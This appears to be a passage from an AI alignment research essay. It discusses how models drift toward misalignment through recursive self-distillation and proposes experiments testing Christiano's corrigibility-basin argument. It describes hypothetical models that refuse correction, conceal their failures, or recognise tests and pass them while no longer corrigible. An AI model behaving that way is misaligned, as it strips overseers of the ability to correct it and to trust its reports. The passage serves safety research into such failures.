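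Dispositions can also grow without anyone training for them. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek (2026) repeatedly trained models to reproduce the predictions they made when given an extra, harmless cue. Models from both the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families became more misaligned on a range of harmful requests over successive rounds, even though they trained only on their own safe answers. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also reports that safety declined when models trained on problems and solutions they had generated themselves. Because the cue or the training objective applies in every round, these results could reflect a recurring push with any multiplier. But they show that starting with a safe model and safe data isn't enough to keep a loop near its starting point.

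A direct test of Christiano's argument would compare lineages in which the model helps correct its successor with lineages in which it doesn't. The overseers would follow the same procedure in both, but in the first group the model would also select training examples, report its own faults and propose fixes. If the argument is right, errors should shrink faster in the first group.

The researchers would have to alter the starting model in several ways. One copy might refuse a single type of correction, another might conceal failures, and a third might misunderstand what counts as a correction. If the alterations were small, comparing each altered lineage with an unaltered one would give the multipliers, as in the paired runs proposed for RLHF. Larger alterations would show where the basin ends. To detect hidden errors and shared drift, they would need agent tasks that played no part in the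 corrections, internal measurements like those of Vo and colleagues, and a fixed set of judgements that the overseers made before the first round.

Christiano and Gillen disagree about how far such results would extend to more capable systems. Christiano expects evidence about corrigibility to arrive long before AI becomes superintelligent, and he expects the relevant predictions to get easier as models improve. Gillen expects an AI that has stopped being corrigible to recognise the tests and pass them. Repeating the experiment with increasingly capable models would show whether their help shrinks errors faster as capability grows, but only while the researchers can keep some tests hidden from them.
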